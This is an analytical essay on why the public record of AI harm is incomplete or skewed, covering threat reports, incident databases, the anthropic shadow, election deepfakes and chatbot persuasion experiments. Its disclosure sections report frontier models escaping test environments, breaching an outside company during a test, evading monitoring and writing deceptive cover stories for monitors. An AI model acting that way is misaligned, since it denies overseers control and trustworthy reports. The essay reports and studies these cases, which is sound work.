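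Counting the whole affair as harm from AI would still overstate AI's role. The operatives used AI to make some fake material, but OpenAI said this was a minority of their work. Anyone compiling statistics on AI harm would have to decide how much of the event to attribute to the chatbot, and there is no agreed way to do that.

Victims are even less able to tell when something is fake. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. Every AI tool that the researchers asked for deceptive election images, video or audio produced convincing fakes. One was a government memo that reported millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, most answered wrongly, even about images they had made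 themselves. They still failed after a California law began requiring companies to attach data about an image's origin and to offer free detection tools.

Forensic specialists may identify AI fakes better than a chatbot does, but a voter or local reporter will often rely on whatever is at hand. People who do not know that a fake came from AI will report it as an ordinary fraud or rumor, if they report it at all. A count of election advertisements labeled as AI likewise misses AI-made advertisements without a label. People also blame AI for genuine pictures, which adds false cases to the record.

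### What companies see and publish

The companies that run the models have the best view of misuse because they hold the logs. Their staff find and ban accounts that break the rules, then describe some of these cases in threat reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases of scams, influence operations and cyber threats, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams and Chinese influence operations, among other cases. Such reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens and of how people do it. They can't show how common it is, because they leave out cases that investigators missed or chose not to publish. A company also sees only its own service. If someone downloads an open model and runs it privately, there may be no log for any company to search.

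Companies also decide how much detail to release. OpenAI did not name the outlets that had published the Iranian articles. It may have wanted to spare publications that had been deceived, but readers of those articles could not learn from the report that the authors were fake. NBC News later found at least 21 of the articles, under four of the false names, on the website of Middle East Monitor, which then took down the author pages.

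Casper and colleagues call this bias selective disclosure. Their example is Bing Chat, a web assistant that Microsoft launched in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but did not publish a report on what had gone wrong, although other developers could have learned from one. Disclosure was mostly voluntary then. Of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues compared in February 2025, only the European Union had enacted mandatory incident reporting.

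Companies can also keep evidence out of the record by never writing it down. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns businesses that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw, a lawyer could use the email against the company in court. A company that heeds this warning will have no such emails to hide later, but it may also never investigate the flaw.

By September 2026, there was reason to think the unpublished part of the record was large. In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which frontier models had behaved in ways that evaluators would consider problematic. In some cases, models got around safeguards, escaped closed test environments or tried to avoid monitoring. Many of the cases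 were not public.

Some of the incidents counted in this figure came from tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave, some of the attempts failed, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm. The companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape the test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 incidents. To judge the risk, an outsider would need to know how many runs there were, how many were designed to provoke misbehavior, and what happened in the rest. The companies are far better placed to know this than anyone else.

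### Models the public cannot use

The public record is thinnest for the most capable models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

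OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The evidence for a lack of measured harm comes mostly from released models. Criminals cannot misuse a model they cannot reach, so the absence of such misuse is not evidence of what they would do with access. Unreleased models can still cause harm. During a test, unreleased OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public found out because the breach affected an outside company, but an incident that stays inside a laboratory may never become public.

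Some evidence may be missing even from the companies' own logs. Developers have often monitored models by reading the reasoning the models write before acting. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Outsiders cannot check this account, but if it is right, a clean-looking log is weaker evidence of safety for these models than for earlier ones.

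### Incident databases

Several organizations keep public lists of harm from AI. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which accepts public submissions and relies heavily on news reports. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news.

For a case to reach such a list, somebody usually has to notice the harm, connect it to AI, and tell a journalist, who then has to decide it is worth a story. If each of these four steps happens half the time, only one case in 16 gets through. In the summer of 2026, an editor could have read about the Peruvian school event and had no reason to list it. The chance also varies a lot by type of harm and by country, since a local newspaper in a language with few speakers is easy to miss.

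A single confirmed case in a database is enough to disprove the claim that some harm has never happened, but a database is much less useful for judging trends. Entries can increase because AI causes more harm, more people use it, or journalists have become more interested in it. A steady count is equally hard to interpret. Estimating a rate requires knowing how often people used the systems and what fraction of the harm reached the database, and a list of news stories contains neither figure.

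### Diffuse and slow harms

Harm from AI is less likely to be reported when it is spread across many people. A bank that loses $10 million to criminals using AI will call the police, but few people will bother to report a theft of $1, even if the criminals take it from 10 million people. Diffuse harm need not be criminal. Suppose a model that screens job applications gives slightly higher scores to one group's way of writing. Each rejected applicant loses only a small chance of a job, and none can show that the model made the difference. Investigators can find the pattern only by comparing thousands of decisions, which usually requires the employer's data.

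Casper and colleagues warn that policymakers who rely only on existing evidence will neglect harms like this because such harms are hard to study. Standard tests, called benchmarks, do not necessarily supply the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study which found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability. A developer could therefore raise a model's safety score by making it more capable without making it safer.

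Other harms take a long time to detect or attribute. The fake Iranian journalists published for about 15 months before OpenAI exposed them, even though that was a discrete operation with named authors. Researchers will need years of data to tell whether AI or an ordinary economic swing caused the apparent fall in employment among young workers.

Scientists have sometimes predicted harms that were slow to appear. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who write that early studies of global warming and the ozone hole predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and that these predictions motivated people to check. If governments had funded research only into damage already measured, people would have started looking for this damage later.

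What gets studied depends on who does the research. Casper and colleagues describe an analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which found that the papers overwhelmingly emphasized performance over users' rights and ethical principles. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) adds that only 2% of them mentioned any possible negative effect. That sample predates ChatGPT, and much more research on AI risks has appeared since. Company money may be a more lasting influence. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. These ties don't prove that their results are biased, but studies of other industries have found that company-funded research tends to favor the company.

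### The anthropic shadow

Nobody could record a harm that left no one alive. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates of the risk of such events based on history will be too low.

Their simplest example is a huge volcanic eruption. Let P be the chance that one occurs in a given period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among people who are alive afterwards, the probability that an eruption lies in their past is

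PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues set the chance of an eruption at 50% and the chance that people survive one at 10%. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would then have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those, as well as on the 500 planets without one. Of the 550 inhabited planets, 50, or about 9%, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times that. As the chance of survival falls toward zero, this ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to end humanity, people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

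Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) accepts that the Earth's survival is a biased guide to how often cosmic catastrophes happen, and proposes an upper limit on their rate that does not depend on it. The limit is based on models of when habitable planets form. If catastrophes were frequent, observers would mostly find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late.

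In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that survivorship does not weaken the evidence from a history without fatal eruptions. Thomas agrees that such a history is less informative if we take people's survival as given. But survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, because people are more likely to survive if they are, and Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out.

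To check this with the figures above, suppose the chance of an eruption is either 50% or 10%, and Q is still 10%. A period with no eruption has a probability of 50% in the first case and 90% in the second, so a quiet period favors the lower risk by a factor of 1.8. If people take their survival as given, the probabilities of a quiet period become 91% and 99%, and it favors the lower risk by a factor of only about 1.09. But the chance of surviving was 55% in the first case and 91% in the second, so survival itself favors the lower risk by a factor of about 1.65. Multiplying 1.65 by 1.09 gives 1.8 again.

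The disagreement is over whether people may count their own survival as evidence. Thomas compares two fishing nets. Someone who catches only large fish in a net with six-inch holes has learned little about small ones. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the six-inch holes are a sign that the pond has no small fish. Thomas thinks humanity's survival is like the second net, because whether humanity survived depended on how dangerous the world was.

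This dispute matters less for AI than for natural hazards with long geological records, such as asteroids and eruptions. Ćirković and colleagues list AI among the possible causes of extinction, but they mainly analyze those natural hazards. Powerful AI systems have existed for only a few years, so even if Thomas is right that survival counts fully as evidence, a few years without a disaster are weak evidence about a rare one. The anthropic shadow also has no bearing on disasters that would leave many witnesses, which include most of the harms people fear from AI.

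### The tobacco comparison

Critics of using the absence of measured harm as evidence of safety often compare AI companies to tobacco companies, which spent decades insisting that the evidence against smoking was too weak to act on. S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, helped run its campaign of denial and later turned against it. Casper and colleagues quote his view that a "demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

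The comparison with tobacco fits some parts of the AI debate better than others. Smokers were already dying in large numbers, and in 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded from independent research that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Tobacco companies cast doubt on harm that had already happened and, as Hiscott notes, concealed evidence of it. An AI catastrophe has not occurred, so there are no deaths from one to conceal, and someone who says that nobody has measured one is correct.

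The comparison with tobacco companies fits better where AI companies hold test results and incident logs that outsiders cannot see. Even there, secrecy alone does not show that a company is hiding known harm. Sources told Mills that researchers were still investigating many of the unpublished incidents, which would be an ordinary reason for delay. Neither Casper and colleagues nor Hiscott cites an internal document in which an AI company accepts that its product causes a serious harm that it publicly denies. Evidence like that made the case against the tobacco companies so damaging.

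Unlike tobacco executives, several leaders of AI companies have publicly warned that their technology could be catastrophic. OpenAI also announced in September 2026 that it was pausing training on its most capable models. Hiscott's cynical explanation is that executives exaggerate the danger so that regulators will depend on them for advice. That may explain some of the warnings, but it is less convincing for a pause, because pausing sets a company back against its competitors.

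Casper and colleagues find a closer parallel in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article which argued that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They report that five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to AI or technology companies. The authors later added a note saying that some of them had unlisted affiliations. The article should have disclosed these ties, but it also called for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry, which would make more evidence public. A company trying to hide evidence would be unlikely to ask for these measures.

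The history of tobacco is a good reason to ask who holds the evidence. A request for proof of harm deserves less weight when it comes from a company that keeps the relevant logs private than when it comes from a legislator like Lofgren, who had no such logs.

### Biases that exaggerate harm

Other selection effects make AI look more dangerous than it is. Journalists have more reason to cover a chatbot that threatens someone than the millions of conversations in which nothing happened, and databases built from news stories have the same bias. Many people who see a headline about tens of thousands of incidents will also never learn that most of those incidents caused no known harm.

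Some of those who report threats gain from doing so. A security firm sells protection, so it has an interest in making attackers look formidable. An AI company that publishes a threat report shows its vigilance, and a warning that its new model may be too powerful to release also advertises the model. This does not make the reports false, but it affects which cases get written up and how alarming they sound. Offenders can exaggerate too. OpenAI found that the Russian operatives had claimed credit in their internal reports for events they had not caused.

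The employees who spoke to Axios in November may not be typical either. Someone who fears that a model is out of control has more reason to call a reporter than a colleague who thinks the work is going well. But employees who share the fear may stay silent to protect their jobs. More than two dozen sources are enough to show that the worry is real within the companies, but not how common it is.

Biases that exaggerate harm and biases that hide it tend to affect different cases, so they do not simply cancel out. Press attention inflates the record of strange and frightening behavior by AI agents, while small frauds and subtle discrimination still go unreported. Correcting for that inflation would not help anyone estimate how much fraud and discrimination is missing from the record.

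## Did AI fail to sway elections, or could no one have seen it?

Before the 2024 elections, many experts expected AI fakes to deceive voters on a large scale. There is good evidence that this did not happen. The evidence that AI changed no votes is much weaker, because polls and election results can't reveal a shift of a fraction of a percentage point, and some elections are decided by less than that. Experiments have found that chatbots can change people's political opinions, although participants had agreed to take part in the conversations.

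### The counts from 2024

PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* describes why people were worried. The 2024 US presidential election was the first since the public gained wide access to AI image, audio and video generators. In January, a political consultant arranged robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. Sixteen states enacted laws on AI in elections and campaigns.

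Companies, researchers and journalists then counted the fakes, and most of them found few. In December 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checking partners rated during the year's major elections. That figure covers only what fact-checkers chose to examine, leaves out fakes that nobody recognized as AI, and counts every item equally, however many people saw it. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, collected nearly 1,000 examples of misinformation about the presidential election and linked 6% of them to generative AI, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024). That is at least six times Meta's share, which suggests that such figures depend heavily on who compiles the list, but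 it is still small.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 27 pieces of viral AI content across the British, French and European Parliament elections that summer. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* adds that most people who saw them already agreed with them. In another study that PetaPixel mentions, only one in 20 Britons recognized any of the most widely shared political deepfakes. Fakes that few people saw, and that mainly reached people who already agreed with them, are unlikely to have changed many votes. The institute later studied the US election and again found no measurable effect on the result, but said this was mainly because data on how voters responded was lacking.

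In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan asked whether the people behind the fakes had needed AI. They reviewed every case on a list kept by the magazine WIRED and judged whether somebody had meant to deceive. They counted a fabricated recording of a candidate as deceptive, but not a parody or a chatbot's wrong answer to an honest question. They found that 39 of the 78 cases were deceptive, and argued that people could have made equally misleading content cheaply without AI. If they are right, AI added little risk in these cases, though some of the deceptive fakes may still have fooled people.

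Organizations that oppose heavy regulation drew stronger conclusions. The Abundance Institute, which promotes new technologies, gathered about 42 weeks of data before the US election and found "no evidence that generative AI negatively affected the process or the outcome". Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics expert at the University at Buffalo, was more cautious. Poynter (2024) quotes him as saying that AI's impact "may appear muted because traditional formats were still more effective".

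These counts have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion, so together they are stronger evidence than any one of them alone. To turn a national election by deception, a fake has to reach a great many voters, usually in public, where the other side has every reason to expose it. Someone would very likely have detected such a fake in 2024, but nobody did. Casado and the other sceptics were therefore right at least that the predicted flood of decisive deepfakes did not come, whether or not new laws and company rules helped to prevent it.

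### Why the lists were so short

It is harder to say whether AI changed votes in less spectacular ways. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, concluded that there was too little data to tell. They had warned a year earlier that the talk of catastrophe rested on very little evidence, but they thought it just as rash to declare that 2024 was "the AI election that wasn't".

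Their own project at New York University shows how hard it was to find examples. They tried to build a comprehensive archive of AI in American political communication, with help from the trade association of political consultants. The consultants sent in very little, perhaps because voters dislike AI in campaigns. Research assistants then scrolled through Meta's and Google's public archives of political ads, looking for a small gray line that read "digitally created". They could not search for the label because neither company included it in the data researchers can download. The archive ended up with 71 examples, many of which the national press had already covered.

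Other teams did little better. Brennen and colleagues mention three databases with fewer than 100 examples each, and one at Purdue University with just under 500, which went back to 2017 and included posts by ordinary users. They considered even the largest "nowhere near representative" of what was online. So a short list of fakes partly reflects how little the platforms let anyone see. It is an especially poor guide to county and state races, which fewer reporters cover and where some researchers had expected AI to matter more.

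Lists of misinformation also leave out AI propaganda that deceives nobody. In Indonesia, the party Golkar posted a video in which an AI version of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar also supported, soon won the presidency, as Michigan Public reported. Viewers knew that Suharto was dead, so a fact-checker had little to correct. The video may have stirred nostalgia or had no effect, and the election result doesn't show which.

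### The Slovak recording

People who believe that a deepfake has already decided an election usually cite Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 30, 2023, an audio clip spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both said the clip was fake, but they had trouble answering it because Slovak law restricts campaigning and media coverage in the 48 hours before an election. Robert Fico's party, Smer, came first with about 23% of the vote, and Progressive Slovakia came second with about 18%.

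Progressive Slovakia's loss looked like a late upset because some exit polls had put it ahead, but the gap between those polls and the result can't be evidence that the clip worked. Exit polls survey people who have just voted, and these voters had already had two days to hear the clip. If it had changed their votes, the exit polls would have reflected that, so the gap is a sign of polling error.

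Šimečka would have finished first without the clip only if it moved about 2.5% of all voters from his party to Fico's, or about 5% from his party to others. That is a lot for one recording, though not impossible. Nobody knows how many people heard it and believed it. *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024), by Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, argues that foreign commentators exaggerated the clip's importance and neglected the conditions that helped it spread, such as politicians who passed on disinformation themselves and Slovaks' low trust in their institutions. The clip may have moved some votes, but the only evidence that it decided the election is its timing.

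### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI far more in the 2026 midterms than in 2024. The best figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track American campaign advertising. They estimated that campaigns spent about $50,000 on ads made or enhanced with AI in the 2024 elections, as Shuham (2026) reported in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*. By May 2026 they had found 33 such ads, with spending of about $20 million, and by early September at least 164 ads, with spending of just under $80 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The total passed $137 million by mid-October. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported a final total of $187 million, more than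 3,000 times the amount for 2024. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party placed 90% of the ads.

Even this is an undercount. The Wesleyan Media Project found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and having its staff look for telltale images. All three methods would miss a script written by a chatbot and read by an actor. In the September count, 69% of the ads had no disclaimer, so a researcher who relied on disclaimers alone would have missed them. The NYU team relied heavily on such labels in 2024.

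Many of the ads were jokes or fantasies that few viewers would have taken for real. Amos (2026), in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, describes ads showing Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman and Steve Hilton, a candidate for governor of California, as a gladiator. Others were closer to the deepfakes people had feared in 2024. According to PolitiFact, the group Citizens for Sanity posted six ads against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, including one in which a lifelike Talarico says that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist".

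After the midterms, NPR reported that AI ads had not swayed voters. This can mean that no AI ad is known to have decided a race, or that the ads had no effect on anyone's vote. The first claim concerns only what is publicly known. Testing the second would require comparing, for example, television markets that a campaign randomly chose to show an AI ad with markets where it showed a conventional one. Spending totals don't provide such a comparison because they measure only the campaigns' effort.

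Wins and losses are no better as evidence. Hilton did not become governor, but he might have lost by more without the gladiator ad. Republicans placed most of the AI ads, so the ads would look effective in a good year for Republicans and useless in a bad one, whatever voters thought of them. The ads may also have pushed votes in both directions. Democrats mostly avoided AI and tried to turn their opponents' use of it against them, and one of Talarico's ads carried the line "Made by humans, not AI". If an AI ad wins over some viewers and repels as many others, the result looks the same as if nobody had watched it.

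Campaigns would have spent most of the $187 million on advertising anyway. AI could therefore have changed the outcome only if the AI ads worked better or worse than the ads they replaced, or if they were so cheap to make that campaigns could run many more of them.

The few existing tests of this point in different directions. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026), published in a magazine read by campaign professionals, reports on a study in which consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people. But viewers who dislike an attack ad may still remember the accusation. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* covers a Utah Valley University study in which deepfakes changed opinions as effectively as genuine recordings and viewers found them at least as credible. Even if deepfakes are no more persuasive,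 they give a campaign more freedom, because it can choose the words, whereas it can use a genuine recording only if the opponent really said something damaging.

### Experiments with chatbots

Unlike an ad, a chatbot can answer objections, and researchers have tested persuasion by chatbots far more thoroughly than persuasion by AI ads. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (*Science*, December 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model prompted to change their view, and rated the statement again.

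The models were persuasive, partly because people could converse with them. Talking with a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when given better instructions. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than a point. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most effective techniques, opinions moved by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who started out opposed.

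Most of the immediate effect of a roughly nine-minute conversation had faded a month later, but about 36% to 42% remained.

The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, some of it false. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check more than 466,000 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% when the researchers had not optimized for persuasion. This does not prove that the false claims made the models more persuasive, because a model pushed to produce more facts may run out of true ones.

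Opinions on issues are easier to move than votes for president. Hause Lin and colleagues tested votes more directly in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in *Nature* on the same day. About two months before the 2024 election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point preference scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. The larger effect was about four times what earlier studies had found for video ads in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns.

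Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland before the 2025 elections, with 1,530 and 2,118 people, and the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The models also strongly shifted Massachusetts residents' views on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. One likely reason for the difference is that Americans already had firm opinions of Trump, while fewer people have firm opinions about psychedelics. As in the British study, the models relied on facts and evidence, and they became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for their opponents.

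These numbers measure shifts on a 100-point scale, not changes in votes. Someone who moves four points, from 5 to 9, will still vote for Trump. Only people near the middle can change sides after a shift that small.

### From the laboratory to a campaign

Persuasion experiments leave out the hardest part of a campaign, getting voters' attention. Researchers pay participants to have conversations that most voters would never start. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how many people would choose to have long, demanding political arguments with an AI system. Outside the laboratory, the people most willing to talk to a partisan chatbot are probably those who already agree with it, like the audience for the viral items in Europe.

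Competing messages also dilute the effect. In an experiment, participants hear one side and answer the survey a few minutes later. A voter who hears the same arguments in September will then see the other party's ads, talk to relatives and read the news, and may forget the chatbot before November. Some participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want, which would inflate the measured effect.

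Suppose a chatbot moves people by 10 points in an experiment. If 5% of voters have such a conversation during a campaign and 40% of the effect lasts until election day, the average shift over the whole electorate is

0.05 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.2 points

If the other party runs its own chatbot and it is half as successful, the net shift is 0.1 points. The vote would barely change, even though the experiment correctly measured an effect that is very large by the standards of political science.

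Research on older methods of persuasion is consistent with this. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 earlier field experiments and added nine of their own. In most of these experiments, researchers chose at random which voters would get letters, phone calls or visits from real campaigns, then compared them with voters who got none. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Campaigns could sometimes persuade people early on, but the effect had usually faded by election day. Contact had more effect in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. This fits the large effect that Lin and colleagues found in Massachusetts.

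The average effect of zero across the 49 experiments is the best reason to doubt that AI has swayed many votes for president. But few of the experiments dealt with television or online ads, and none tested a machine that could argue with a voter for as long as the voter liked. Some of the campaigns could also have had small effects even though the average was zero.

Kalla and several colleagues later tested chatbots in two survey experiments with 10,417 people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign ads once people had been exposed to either. Chen and colleagues estimated that, including the cost of reaching people, a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But campaigns can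 buy more television time whenever they have the money, and they had no comparable way to get millions of people to use a chatbot. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet have much more potential for mass persuasion than existing methods, but that this could change if exposure became easier.

Exposing voters to AI persuasion may become easier, because people already consult chatbots about other things. They choose to ask, they may trust the assistant more than a campaign, and they can return to it for months. A laboratory conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot has none of these features, so experiments could understate the influence of a familiar assistant even if they overstate that of a campaign's own bot.

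### What polls could have detected

Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Suppose that 8% of voters did so, and that these conversations raised one candidate's share of the vote among them by 3 percentage points. The 3 points are an assumption for the sake of the example. Across all voters, the candidate would gain

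0.08 × 3 = 0.24 points

A gain of 0.24 points is enough to decide a very close race. In 2020 Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million, a margin of about 0.24 points. A gain of that size would be about 12,000 votes there. If they all came from the other candidate, the margin would change by twice as much.

Polls could not have detected an effect this small. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. If a pollster questioned 1,000 people before the conversations and another 1,000 afterwards, the chance of finding a statistically significant difference would be about 5.1%, compared with 5% if the chatbots had no effect. With so little statistical power, a null result would be no evidence of safety, as in the octreotide trial.

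If the electorate is evenly divided, each of the two polls needs about 3.92/s² people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the shift, where s is the shift as a proportion of the vote (0.0024 in this example).

| Share of voters reached | Shift among them | Shift in total vote | People needed in each poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1 point | 0.08 points | 6.1 million |
| 8% | 3 points | 0.24 points | 680,000 |
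| 30% | 3 points | 0.9 points | 48,000 |
| 50% | 10 points | 5 points | 1,600 |

Ordinary polls could have detected a 5-point shift, and pollsters who saw one would have looked for a cause. The lack of any such unexplained swing is good evidence against the most dramatic forecasts, but almost no evidence about the smaller shifts in the table.

Larger polls would not solve the problem, because they reduce only sampling error. In 2020 national polls overstated Biden's lead by about 4 points, according to the American Association for Public Opinion Research, mainly because of errors that more interviews would not have fixed. Even a perfect poll would show only that opinion had moved, not whether AI had moved it, because many other things can change opinion in the last weeks of a campaign.

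Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't is no better, because the two groups differ in age, education and interest in politics, and each of these can easily make a difference of more than 3 points in how people vote. Random assignment would remove this problem. If researchers could give the conversations to one group and keep them from another, about 4,400 people in each would be enough to detect a 3-point effect. But researchers can't forbid people to use a chatbot they already have. If they instead encouraged one group to use it, and this led an extra 20% of that group to try it, the difference between the groups would shrink to 0.6 points, and detecting it would require about 109,000 people in each.

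Experiments on that scale are possible. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) worked with an organization that spent $8.9 million on online ads against Trump in 2020, and randomly assigned about 2 million voters in five states to see the ads or not. They found no average effect on turnout, though the ads seemed to raise it slightly among voters who leaned toward Biden and lower it slightly among those who leaned toward Trump. They could measure turnout because public records in the United States show who voted. Those records don't show whom people voted for, so a study of persuasion on the same scale would have to ask voters, and many would not reply.

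The assumed shift of 3 points is probably too high for 2026. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that 5% to 18% of people's questions to chatbots were political, Bode and Groome report. Most of these asked for facts, such as the date of the election, and far fewer asked for advice on whom to vote for. The models in the experiments were also instructed to persuade, unlike ordinary assistants. And if chatbots nudged some users left and others right, much of the effect would cancel out. So the calculation gives no reason to think that AI decided a close race, but it shows that election results and polls would be a poor way to detect whether a widely used assistant had begun to favor one party slightly. Asking the assistant thousands of political questions and comparing its answers would be quicker and far more sensitive.

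### Harm that vote totals can't show

Some harm to elections does not favor any candidate. Greene, a Princeton researcher whose work Bode and Groome describe, asked chatbots and Google's AI summaries when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. Their accuracy was mostly about 92% to 95%, and it was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. If 8% of American adults, about 21 million people, each asked one such question, an error rate of 5% to 8% would produce between 1 million and 1.7 million wrong answers. Many would do no damage, and people also get wrong answers from friends and websites. But when someone goes to the wrong polling place and gives up, the harm can't be detected in the vote count unless enough people from one party do the same.

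Others fear that people will lose the ability to believe anything. PetaPixel reports that social media users in 2024 were more likely to mistake real photographs for AI than the reverse. Politicians can exploit this doubt. In August 2024 Trump claimed that Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a crowd at a Detroit airport, although reporters and thousands of supporters had been there. That year, one observer described to NPR a "general polluting of the information ecosystem where people just started to give up", in the story that Michigan Public carried. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that by September 2026 experts worried that voters would start doubting what was real as AI campaign ads spread. Bode and Groome report the same concern among election officials, who regard public trust as their most valuable asset.

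Researchers can measure some effects that vote counts don't show. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. Relatively few were deceived, but many were unsure whether the video was real, and those who were unsure reported less trust in news on social media. A fact-checker who asked only how many people believed the video would have concluded that the deception mostly failed. Lower trust in social media may be healthy if people become warier of fakes but still believe reliable reports. To find out, researchers would have to test over several years whether people both accept true reports and reject false ones.

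## Did studies of biological misuse show that AI gives little help?

Several studies have found no statistically significant uplift from AI on tasks related to biological weapons, but most were large enough to detect only very large effects. The best of them, a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, is good evidence that the AI models of that time did not enable many novices to do the work. It does not show whether the models doubled a novice's chance of success, and it is weak evidence about trained biologists or the models of late 2026.

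Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to learn much by counting them, so researchers run experiments. They give one group AI and the internet and another group the internet alone, then compare how well the groups do at harmless or hypothetical versions of an attacker's tasks.

### Two early trials

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published one of the first trials in January 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest gave 12 teams of three people seven weeks to plan a biological attack on paper. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models. Experts scored how workable the plans were and found serious flaws in all of them. The teams with AI did not score significantly better. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN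 Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, give the p-value as 0.64. If AI made no difference at all, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 64% of the time. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

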